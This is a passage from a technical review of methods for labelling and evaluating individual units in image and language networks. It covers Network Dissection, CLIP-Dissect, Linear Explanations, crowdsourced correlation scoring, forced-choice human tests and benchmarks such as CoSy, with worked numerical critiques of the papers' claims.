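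GPT-4's labels passed the 80% requirement for 27 units, compared with 20 for concept induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect. Dalal and colleagues still prefer concept induction, partly because its reasoning can be traced and its labels are more varied. GPT-4 often gave several units the same broad name, such as "Living Room". Broad names have an advantage in this test because nearly any photograph of a living room contains something that a living-room unit responds to.

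### Error margins

The follow-up measured how often each unit is active on photographs that don't show its label, at four thresholds, and called this share the error margin. The team calculated it from the Google photographs, then checked it on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, for which paid workers had filled in missing annotations. In this table, "building" requires units 0 and 63 to pass the threshold together:

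| Label | Photographs | Above zero | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross_walk | Google | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| cross_walk | ADE20K | 21.5% | 16.4% | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| building | Google | 43.4% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| building | ADE20K | 11.5% | 5.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The margin calculated from the Google photographs was too pessimistic for buildings, perhaps because the other photographs in that set included so many buildings. It was far too optimistic for crosswalks at every threshold above zero. At 40% of the maximum, the crosswalk unit was active on more than six times as many of the other photographs in ADE20K as in the Google set.

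Dalal and colleagues conclude that the margins hold or improve on ADE20K, but their overall statistical test includes only the labels for which an earlier test had found a significant improvement. Among all 33 labels listed in the journal article, the share was higher on ADE20K for only 5 at each of the two lower thresholds, but for 15 at the 40% threshold and 18 at 60%. The smallest error margins were therefore the least likely to hold on ADE20K.

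The margins are also easy to misread. The 12.4% margin for a "buffet" unit is the share of photographs without a buffet that activate the unit, but Dalal and colleagues write that the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. If 20 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and all 20 activate the unit, about 121 of the other 980 will too, and 86% of the detections will be wrong.

A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms but also loses correct detections. At 40% of unit 1's maximum, which is 4.36, the Google margin looks good, at 1.5%. But the unit's median activation on the crosswalk photographs in the 2023 test was only 4.13, so it misses more than half of them.

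### The same problem in text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that neurons in BERT, a language model, can also seem to change meaning between datasets. They ranked sentences from four collections by how strongly they activated neurons in the model's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

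Each of these lists alone would have suggested a clear label. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion" and recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the change in a neuron's apparent theme from one text collection to another partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's activation space, and sentences about similar things lie close together. A neuron's top sentences from one collection may therefore share a theme because they are close together in that space, even if the neuron doesn't respond to that theme elsewhere. Random mixtures of neurons produced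 patterns about as often as single neurons did, which fits this explanation. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns.

Some relationships between words and neurons held across collections. The team tested whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. In any single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. Only about 1.6% showed the same steady trend in all four collections, whether up or down, but that is still far more than chance would produce. The neurons therefore have some stable meaning, though much less than results from one collection suggest.

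### What belongs to the unit and what to the images

A unit's activation on a photograph doesn't depend on which collection the photograph comes from. So if a unit in an unchanged network gets a different label on another collection, the direct cause must be the images, their annotations or the activation threshold, which Network Dissection sets separately for each collection. But the change can still show that the unit responds to more than either label describes.

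Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on pool tables, 8 on horses and 2 on everything else. Its label would be "pool table" in a collection full of pool tables, and "horse" in one full of horses but without pool tables. Both labels would be correct but incomplete. If horses activated the unit at only 3, its label in the second collection would still be "horse", because nothing else there activates it more strongly. That label would describe a response too weak to pass the first collection's threshold.

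Activations can distinguish these two cases, but labels and IoU scores alone can't. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of the top ten activations between pairs of sentence collections and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. A label from the collection with weaker activations may still be informative, but it doesn't describe what activates the neuron most.

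Some of the variation is also chance, since a different sample from the same source might have given a different label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated limits on this error for several scoring methods. One method measures how often an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. With probability 1 − δ, the measured score is within

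√( ln(2/δ) / (2 · ρ · (1 − ρ) · n) )

of its true value, where n is the number of images and ρ is the share that show the concept. For dogs, with 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 0.14 in ADE20K and 0.04 in Pascal, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADE20K has almost twice as many images, but it has only about 100 with dogs, whereas Pascal has about 1,200. Choosing the best label from a long list makes both margins wider.

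To measure how stable a label is, Yan and colleagues repeatedly draw new samples from the probing dataset, allowing repeats, and label the unit each time. This gives a set of plausible labels. The guarantee that the set contains the right label assumes the probing images represent the source of interest. If the probing dataset has hardly any horses, its resamples will have hardly any too, so a unit could be labeled "pool table" every time and still be labeled "horse" on Pascal.

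All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the network. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) shows that someone can change a unit's top images while barely changing the network's accuracy. Even then, a wider sample of strongly activating images often reveals the original concept.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, compares how much results vary by chance with how much they change when the prompts come from a different source, using neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code. To find which neurons respond to a "for" loop, for example, a program generates prompts that contain one, choosing the surrounding code, variable names and length at the rates found in a large collection of real programs. It then generates a second set in the same way, and the difference between the two sets' results measures chance variation. When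 Wilam changed those rates instead, the results typically moved 2.34 times as far.

The same comparison would work for scene photographs. Researchers could label the units with two samples from ADE20K and two from Pascal, then compare how often the labels differ within each collection and between the two. If almost no labels changed between two samples of ADE20K, the choice of collection would be responsible for most of the changes that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. Those changes would be weak evidence of a difference between the collections if half the labels changed between the ADE20K samples.

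## How much of a unit's activity the top images cover

A label can also fail within a single collection, on images further down the unit's ranking. Oikarinen and Weng checked for this with CLIP-Dissect, which names a unit from its top 100 images. They displayed random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the rankings for some of the best-described units in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

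The labels tended to fit the images from the top 0.1%. Many images from the top 1% and 5% showed things only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours fit these wider ranges better than labels for objects and scenes did.

Some of this decline is unavoidable. CLIP-Dissect usually searched about 113,000 images, so the top 1% is about 1,130 images and the top 5% about 5,650. If the collection has 300 photographs of buses, at most 300 images in the top 1% can show buses, even for a perfect bus detector. A detector for red doesn't have this limit because thousands of photographs contain something red. The images without buses count against the label "bus" only if the unit still responds to them and the network uses that response.

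These were also favourable cases. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that only 69.7% of units in the Places365 network and 77.8% in the ImageNet network are interpretable. They based the cut-off for interpretability on how well labels matched each unit's ten top images, so a unit can count as interpretable even if its label fits almost nothing in its top 1%.

### Top Impact

To find out whether the lower-ranked images matter, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from its top images. They used the ImageNet ResNet-50 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded two things for each photograph: whether the network's answer became right or wrong, and how much its loss changed. The loss is a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct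 class. They then combined the two changes:

impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

Each change is the value with the unit minus the value without it, as a fraction of the network's total over all photographs. The impact is positive if the unit helps the network with that photograph and negative if it does harm. Top Impact is the share of the total that comes from a fraction β of the images, starting with those that activate the unit most:

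Top Impact(β) = (sum of |impact| over the top β of images) / (sum of |impact| over all images)

If every photograph mattered equally, the top tenth would have a Top Impact of 10%. These are the averages over units:

| Top images | Share of all images | Top Impact, first layer | Top Impact, last block | Top Impact, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
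| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN describes a unit from 15 images, which by these figures carry 0.26% of the unit's effect, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100 images, which carry 1.5%. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a unit's impact is "distributed quite evenly across all inputs".

The top 15 images have nearly nine times the impact of average images, and more than ten times in the last block, where most object detectors are. The top tenth of images has about three times its proportional share, so it is an overstatement to say that a unit's activity is spread "quite evenly" across images.

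The 0.26% is also weak evidence of whether the top 15 images are representative. Suppose a unit responded equally to every dog in the collection and to nothing else. ImageNet has 118 dog classes with 50 validation photographs each, or 5,900 in total, so the top 15 images would account for 0.25% of the unit's effect. Yet anyone who saw them would correctly call the unit a dog detector.

The row for the top tenth of images is better evidence. The imaginary dog unit would get 85% of its effect from those images, and a unit for a rarer object would get all of its effect from them. The real units get 31% on average, or 39% in the last block, so most of their effect comes from images that a simple object label would probably not fit.

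However, the size of this effect depends on how the experimenter removes the unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on ten photographs of lamps and 1 on 990 other photographs, and its impact is proportional to the change in its activation. The lamp photographs account for 100/1,090 of the total impact, or 9%, if the experimenter sets the activation to zero, but 50% if the experimenter fixes it at its average of 1.09. Zeroing the unit removes the activation of 1 that all the photographs share, which counts as an effect on every photograph even though it doesn't help the network tell them apart.

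Top Impact also uses absolute values, so small gains and losses add up instead of cancelling. For example, a unit might have an impact of 1 on each of 100 lamp photographs, +0.05 on each of 5,000 others and −0.05 on each of another 5,000. Its net benefit comes entirely from the lamps, but their Top Impact is only 100/600, or 17%. Absolute values make sense for explaining everything a unit does, including the harm, but are less suitable for measuring what the network gains from it.

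Fixing units at their average or counting only net effects might therefore give the top images a larger share. But the weaker activations would probably still matter. When La Rosa and colleagues masked one range of activations at a time in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, masking the middle ranges changed almost as many answers as masking the strongest.

### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy, Linear Explanations, describes a unit with a short weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × snow + 1 × dog". The method fits the weights to the unit's activations on all images. In this example, the unit's activation should be about 3 on a photograph that certainly shows snow but no dog, and about 1 on a photograph of a dog on grass.

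The method has three steps:

1. The program estimates the probability that each concept appears in each image. It uses either the dataset's own labels or SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.
2. It finds weights that predict the unit's activation from these probabilities, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. It builds the final description one concept at a time, trying the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and keeping the most useful. It stops at ten concepts, or when another concept would improve the correlation between predicted and actual activations by less than 0.02.

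SigLIP suits the first step better than CLIP because it scores each concept separately. CLIP is trained to pick the best-matching text, so "bed" and "lamp" compete even when a photograph shows both. The program fits the weights on 70% of the images, uses 10% to choose the concepts and keeps 20% for testing.

For the last block of the Places365 ResNet-18, descriptions made with SigLIP average 4.25 concepts, and those made with the dataset's labels average 4.70. However, Places365 has labels only for scenes, so a unit that detects lamps could be described as a mixture of bedrooms and hotel rooms, but not with the word "lamp".

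Unit 136 in the last block of the ImageNet ResNet-50 shows what the top images can miss. Its strongest activations are on snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but many of its weaker ones are on dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top images describe the snow and leave out the dogs. The two may be connected, since ImageNet has several classes of sled dog, which are often photographed in snow, but a reader given only the word "snow" wouldn't expect the unit to respond to dogs.

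A weighted sum keeps information about activation strength that a logical formula loses by recording only whether a unit is active. But a sum represents combinations poorly. MILAN's example of a unit that responds to grass only near animals would become something like "1 × grass + 1 × animal", which wrongly predicts a response to an empty lawn.

### Scoring a description by predicting activations

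Oikarinen and Weng score a description by using it to predict the unit's activations on the test images. A second SigLIP model estimates how likely each concept in the description is to appear in an image, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the predicted activation. For a one-word label, the prediction is the probability that the image shows that concept.

The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

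correlation = average over images of (standardised prediction × standardised activation)

Standardising a value means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. An image raises the score if its prediction and activation are both above average or both below, and lowers it if one is above and the other below. A score of 1 means predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

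These are the average scores for units in the last block of two networks. The last two columns repeat the test with a CLIP model making the predictions:

| Description | Places365 ResNet-18 | ImageNet ResNet-50 | Places365, CLIP predicts | ImageNet, CLIP predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| MILAN | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
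| Linear Explanations, dataset labels | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

On the Places365 network, a typical CLIP-Dissect label accounts for about 5% of the variation in a unit's activations, compared with about 19% for a typical Linear Explanation made with SigLIP. The three older methods rank in the same order as when Bai and colleagues had workers rate them on the last block of a Places365 ResNet-18 using top images.

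Linear Explanations had several advantages in this comparison. They were fitted to predict activations, which is what the test measures, and could use several concepts, while the older methods gave one label. The SigLIP version also used a model from the same family as the predictor. When CLIP made the predictions instead, the SigLIP version's score fell the most but was still the highest.

A perfect label wouldn't always score 1, because a yes-or-no concept can't predict differences in activation strength. If ten of 100 photographs show dogs, and a unit has activations of 1 through 10 on those ten and zero on the rest, the label "dog" scores 0.88. That is far above 0.22, so this limit doesn't explain the low scores.

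A second score measures how much the loss on each image changes when the program replaces a unit's activations with the predicted ones. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means as much change as replacing every activation with the unit's average. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.02 and Linear Explanations 0.07, so even the better descriptions prevented only about 7% of the change that using the average causes.

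Oikarinen and Weng list three possible reasons for the low scores: the descriptions may be poor, the predictor may be poor, or the units may have no simple meaning. They believe the third accounts for a large part of the problem, but the scores don't show how much each one contributes. For earlier layers, the predictor is an obvious candidate because it scores whole photographs and can't model a response to one small area.

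### Testing the scores themselves

Most human evaluations show workers only a unit's top images, so the ratings measure the unit's precision, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. This is much narrower than correlation, because the score stays the same whether the concept appears in none of the other images or in all of them.

Correlation does take them into account. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 50 photographs of lamps and zero on 950 others. Three labels would score as follows:

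| Label | Photographs that show it | Share of active images that fit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | the 50 lamps | 100% | 1.00 |
| furnishings | the 50 lamps and 50 others | 100% | 0.69 |
| desk lamp | 25 of the lamps | 50% | 0.70 |

Workers who saw only the active images would rate "furnishings" as highly as "lamp".

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by adding wrong labels or removing correct ones. Only five reliably fell in both cases: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. They describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable.

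Even correlation failed when calculated on a mix of top and random images. Chiaburu and colleagues tested sparse features on this kind of mix, so their prediction scores may not penalise descriptions that are too broad or too narrow.

### Crowdsourcing the whole range

To measure correlation, human raters have to judge whether a description fits images from the whole dataset. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.06, including fees, for each task of 15 images on Amazon Mechanical Turk. At that price, having three workers judge all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost $600 for one description of one unit, or $600,000 for the 1,000 descriptions they wanted to test.

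A small random sample takes much less work, but it usually misses the concept. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, a sample of 90 has about a 9% chance of including one. The team therefore used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for the uneven selection.

Correlation is an average of products, and most images contribute very little to it. The largest contributions tend to come from images that strongly activate the unit and show the concept. Which images show the concept isn't known in advance, so the program uses rough estimates from SigLIP to favour images with a large expected contribution. If an image is 50 times as likely to be picked as it would be under random sampling, it gets one fiftieth of the weight in the average. Errors in SigLIP's estimates make the sampling less efficient, but the weighting prevents them from biasing the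 result.

Workers also make mistakes, which is a problem especially for rare concepts. With an error rate of 23%, a worker who judged all 50,000 images would correctly mark about 38 of the 50 that show the concept and wrongly mark about 11,500 of the others. The team used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to appear. If the prior is 5% and two of three workers say yes, the probability that the concept is present rises to only 15%, though a majority vote would count it as present. If all three say yes, the probability is still only 66%.

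In the 2025 preprint, these two techniques cut the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. The higher figure is the cost of reaching the same accuracy with random sampling, not of judging every image. Choosing the images cut the cost by a factor of about 30, and combining the ratings cut it by a further factor of about five.

The published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, reports a smaller saving, with the cost falling from about $90,000 to $2,160. The sampling now cut the cost about 13-fold, and the ratings cut it about 3-fold. The team had estimated the workers' error rate at 13% from five units with clear concepts such as "lizard". A larger test with ten units raised the estimate to 23%, so the published study used 180 images and three workers per description, up from 90 images and two workers.

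### Which descriptions came first

Both versions compared five methods on 100 random units from each of two networks trained on ImageNet: a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches instead of using a stack of convolutional layers. Linear Explanations could use only one concept in this comparison. INVERT, which Bykov and colleagues introduced, picks labels from a dataset's classes. In MAIA, a language model can inspect top images, generate new ones and edit existing images before it writes a description.

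The preprint lists these average correlations. "People" means that the prior was the same for every image, and "people and SigLIP" means that SigLIP supplied the prior:

| Method | ResNet-50, people | ResNet-50, people and SigLIP | Transformer, people | Transformer, people and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
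| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column and again in the published study, where the best correlations were still only about 0.2. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it was the only one of the five methods fitted to the whole range of activations.

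The columns with SigLIP are weaker evidence for this ranking because Linear Explanations also use SigLIP to choose concepts, so the same mistake could make a wrong description look right. On people's ratings alone, Linear Explanations led the next-best method in the preprint by little more than one standard error on each network. In the published study, their lead over CLIP-Dissect on those ratings was not statistically significant on either network. The study therefore gives better evidence that all five methods describe units poorly than that Linear Explanations describe them best.

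The methods based on language models did no better overall than the simpler ones. MAIA cost about $65 to describe 100 units of the ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of the transformer. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect write overly specific descriptions because they focus on the strongest activations, and that the quality of their descriptions varies more from unit to unit. The study ran both methods with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since surpassed. A better model might write more consistent descriptions, but it would still need to be shown images that activate a unit more weakly to describe what they have in common.

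In an earlier study by Bai and colleagues, workers strongly preferred Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions to CLIP-Dissect's on a Places365 network. This preference doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, since the workers saw only top images, and a very specific description can fit those well.

The networks differ too, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the ranking might change on models trained on Places365. Methods based on Network Dissection could do better on those models, because Broden's labels suit scenes better than they suit ImageNet's many animal species. The crowdsourced study included none of these methods, because the team chose the five methods for it with an automated test on the two ImageNet networks.

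The 2024 scores partly support this warning. Network Dissection's correlation was 66% of CLIP-Dissect's on the ImageNet ResNet-50 but 92% on the Places365 ResNet-18. Linear Explanations still scored well above both on the Places365 network, although the scores relied on SigLIP rather than people to determine which images fitted the descriptions.

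## Whether people and models can predict a unit from its top images

The tests so far scored verbal descriptions, but researchers often look at a unit's top images and form an impression without writing one. To measure how much the images alone convey, researchers can show them to a person and ask which of two new pictures activates the unit more. This answer can be scored regardless of how the person would describe the unit.

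The studies below all took their images from ImageNet or generated them from ImageNet's class names. Many of the networks were trained on ImageNet, and others on much larger collections of web images. None of the studies used scene photographs or networks trained on Places365.

### The forced-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this test to compare top images with synthetic ones, which a program makes by repeatedly adjusting a picture's pixels to raise the unit's activation. Supporters of the technique hoped these images would show more precisely what a unit responds to, since a photograph always contains things the unit doesn't respond to.

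The team tested units from a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Each trial had three steps:

1. The participant sees nine images that strongly activate the unit on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. These reference images are either all photographs or all synthetic.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from near each end of the unit's ranking of 50,000 ImageNet validation images.
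3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the unit more, and says how confident they are.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first experiment had 10 participants and 45 units, and the second had 23 participants and 80 units:

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
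| Second | nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second | one strong | 73% | 64% |

Participants who saw no reference images did little better than chance, so the test photographs alone weren't enough to identify the answer. With photographs as references, participants were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In the second experiment, the 13 participants with no experience of such networks did about as well as the 10 with experience.

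These results are a good reason to use top images. Finding them takes little compute, because the program only has to run existing photographs through the network and sort them, whereas synthetic images need a separate optimisation for each unit. Top images are also real, so they show how the unit behaves on the kind of input the network is meant to handle. People also learned more from them than from synthetic images.

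The comparison favours photographs in one way, because the reference and test photographs came from the same extremes of the same ranking. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to predict how a unit responds to natural images. The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs. When the team stopped the optimisation at the activation level that photographs reach, the resulting images barely resembled anything meaningful.

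### Less extreme test images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. About 30 people judged each unit. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others had first trained on 400 million web images.

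People were right about 80% of the time for every network when they had photographs as references. No newer network had units easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images.

The team then made the test harder for two of the networks, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained with CLIP's method. The reference images stayed the same, but the test images came from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very end. Even at the 99th percentile, Zimmermann and colleagues report a "drastic drop" in performance, and people shown synthetic references scored close to chance. Units that were easy to predict in the original test were not necessarily easy in the harder one.

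Part of the drop is unavoidable for units that detect rare things. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so the test images for a perfect detector of one class would no longer show that class at the 99th percentile. Dogs make up 11.8% of the images, so the test images for a perfect dog detector would still show dogs at the 95th percentile, but not at the 85th. A person who understood either unit perfectly could therefore fail the harder test.

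Zimmermann and colleagues defend the harder test by pointing out that the units' activations form one smooth distribution, with no separate peak for the strongest images. They therefore expect units to behave similarly on the weaker test images. But a unit with a smooth distribution can still respond to different subjects at different activation levels, as some units did in the Places365 network that La Rosa and colleagues studied.

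The success rates of 80% to 92% therefore apply only to predictions about a unit's extremes. By the Top Impact measure, the top tenth of images accounts for less than a third of an average unit's effect on the network, so people may predict the extremes well and still know little about most of what the unit does.

### Answering by elimination

A participant can also pass the test by working out what the unit doesn't detect. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, checked this by keeping the weakest images on the screen but replacing the top images with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People were still right in 60.0% of trials for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, both models from the 2023 study.

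In that study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues argue that the order reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline, because the ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26. However, the reversal depends on subtracting the baselines. The networks are practically tied if each gain is instead divided by the largest gain possible. The ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points (from a baseline of 60%), or 57.5%, and the transformer gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4, or 56.9%.

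Scene photographs would probably make the forced-choice test even easier to pass for the wrong reason. Suppose a unit detects lamps, its top images are all bedrooms and its weakest are all beaches. Someone who thinks the unit detects beds will still correctly choose a new bedroom over a new beach.

Colin and colleagues' replacement test could catch this mistake. Participants see nine top images with heat maps and one synthetic image, then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. Someone who clicked on the bed instead of the lamp would score badly.

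The score depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in the new photograph's heat map. A click on a pixel of average activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest pixel scores 100. If 60% of pixels lie below the average, a click at the 80th percentile scores 75 because it ranks halfway between the average and the strongest pixel.

The paper treats 50 as chance, but random clicks would average only 45 in this example. They would average 35 if the feature were active in a smaller area, so that 80% of pixels lay below the average. The score was meant to solve the problem of baselines that vary between features, but its own baseline still varies.

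Colin and colleagues tested sparse features from six vision transformers. The median score was 86 for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, and between 71 and 80 for four models of similar size trained by other methods, including CLIP. The test assumes that the feature is active somewhere in the photograph, so it doesn't measure whether people can predict when the feature will be active. ImageNet photographs also tend to have one main object, so a participant might score well by clicking on it without understanding the feature.

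In a second task, participants described each feature in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, averaging 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score in the clicking test and the lowest agreement between people's descriptions, so people can evidently find a row of top images clear and still interpret it differently.

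### The Machine Interpretability Score

Running the forced-choice test on every unit of GoogLeNet would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. They call the result the Machine Interpretability Score, though some later work calls it the Mechanistic Interpretability Score.

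For each test image, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result A for the test image that activates the unit strongly and B for the other. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α × (A − B))

The function σ turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 50%. The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises, and the team set it using 5% of the human-rated units from the 2023 study. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test images.

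The paper gives α as 0.16, and the program presumably divides A − B by this value rather than multiplying by it. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so A − B is at most 4, and multiplying would limit p to about 65%, yet the paper reports scores as high as 0.99. Suppose the strong test image has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the other test image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then A is 0.30, B is −0.10, and p is σ(0.40/0.16), or 92%.

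Across the units from the 2023 study, the machine and human scores correlated at 0.80. The highest possible correlation was about 0.82, because each human score came from only about 30 people. To test the machine score's predictions, the team also ran the forced-choice test on new units with 236 people. For a GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

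The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, all trained at least partly on ImageNet. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54.

The score measures how easily someone could match a unit's extreme images by their appearance, so a high score doesn't show that the unit has learned anything useful or contributes much to the network's answers. In a ResNet-50, the score was above chance before training, apparently because many untrained units responded to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people find easy to understand, and later replaces them with more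 complex ones.

High-scoring units seem less likely to be accidents of one training run. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) compared four networks that they describe as trained on ImageNet. They matched each unit to the unit in another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In all 12 comparisons, higher-scoring units tended to have more strongly correlated matches.

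### A vision-language model as judge

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues also studied units that recur across networks, but used a vision-language model to judge the units' top images. They call two units "Rosetta Neurons" if each is the other's closest match when the networks process the same images. They paired image generators with recognition models such as OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and used 50,000 images that the generators made from ImageNet's class names.

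GPT-5.4 was given each unit's top 20 images with their activation maps and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The prompt allowed features that are hard to name, such as a texture. GPT-5.4 judged five groups of 100 shared units and five groups of 100 other units at each model size. As OpenCLIP models grew, it found a single feature for a larger share of the shared units and a smaller share of the others.

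The team showed GPT-5.4 between 2 and 50 images per unit, and it found a single feature less often as the number increased. The rates began to level off at around 20 images, and the gap between shared and other units stayed about the same throughout.

To check whether GPT-5.4 had understood the units, the team tested it on five groups of 100 random units from one OpenCLIP model. After seeing a unit's top 20 images, GPT-5.4 received ten new images in random order and had to pick those that would activate the unit. Five were the next highest in the ranking, and five came from the bottom half. GPT-5.4 classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

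It found only 70% of the strongly activating images, even though these ranked 21st to 25th out of 50,000, and wrongly picked about 11% of the weakly activating ones. Because the strongly activating images rank so high, the test is as extreme as the original forced-choice test and doesn't measure performance on images further down the ranking.

The test also doesn't directly check the verdict that a unit has one feature. If a polysemantic unit responds to both dogs and buses, GPT-5.4 could say so and then correctly pick new pictures of both. Dravid and colleagues report one accuracy for all units, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5.4 predicted units better when it had found a single feature. They also acknowledge that the verdict depends on how broad a feature can be, since a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one feature if "mammals" counts as one.

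Excess kurtosis, a measure that doesn't involve GPT-5.4, showed a similar trend. It is high when a unit's activation is close to average on most inputs and far from average on a few. In OpenCLIP, it rose with model size for the shared units but stayed flat or fell slightly for the others. This supports the conclusion that shared units become more selective, though a unit that responded strongly to a few dogs and a few buses could also have high kurtosis.

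## Testing a description with generated images: SIEVE and LINE

A photo collection may have few examples of what a description names, but an image generator can generate images of "kayaking" or "bedside lamps". If the generated images strongly activate the unit, the description has passed a test on images that weren't used to write it.

Describe-and-Dissect used generated images to choose among its five candidate labels. Two methods from 2026 rely on them more heavily. SIEVE, which Ji and colleagues published in March and presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, discards labels whose generated images often fail to activate the unit. In LINE, which Zaigrajew and colleagues released in April, a language model proposes descriptions one at a time, guided by how strongly the images generated from earlier descriptions activated the unit.

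### The CoSy benchmark

Kopf and colleagues turned the idea into a benchmark called CoSy, short for "Concept Synthesis", which scores descriptions from any method:

1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws 50 pictures of the description.
2. The program runs these pictures through the network, together with a set of control images, and records the unit's mean activation on each. The controls are usually the validation photographs from the network's own training dataset.
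3. The program compares the two sets of activations.

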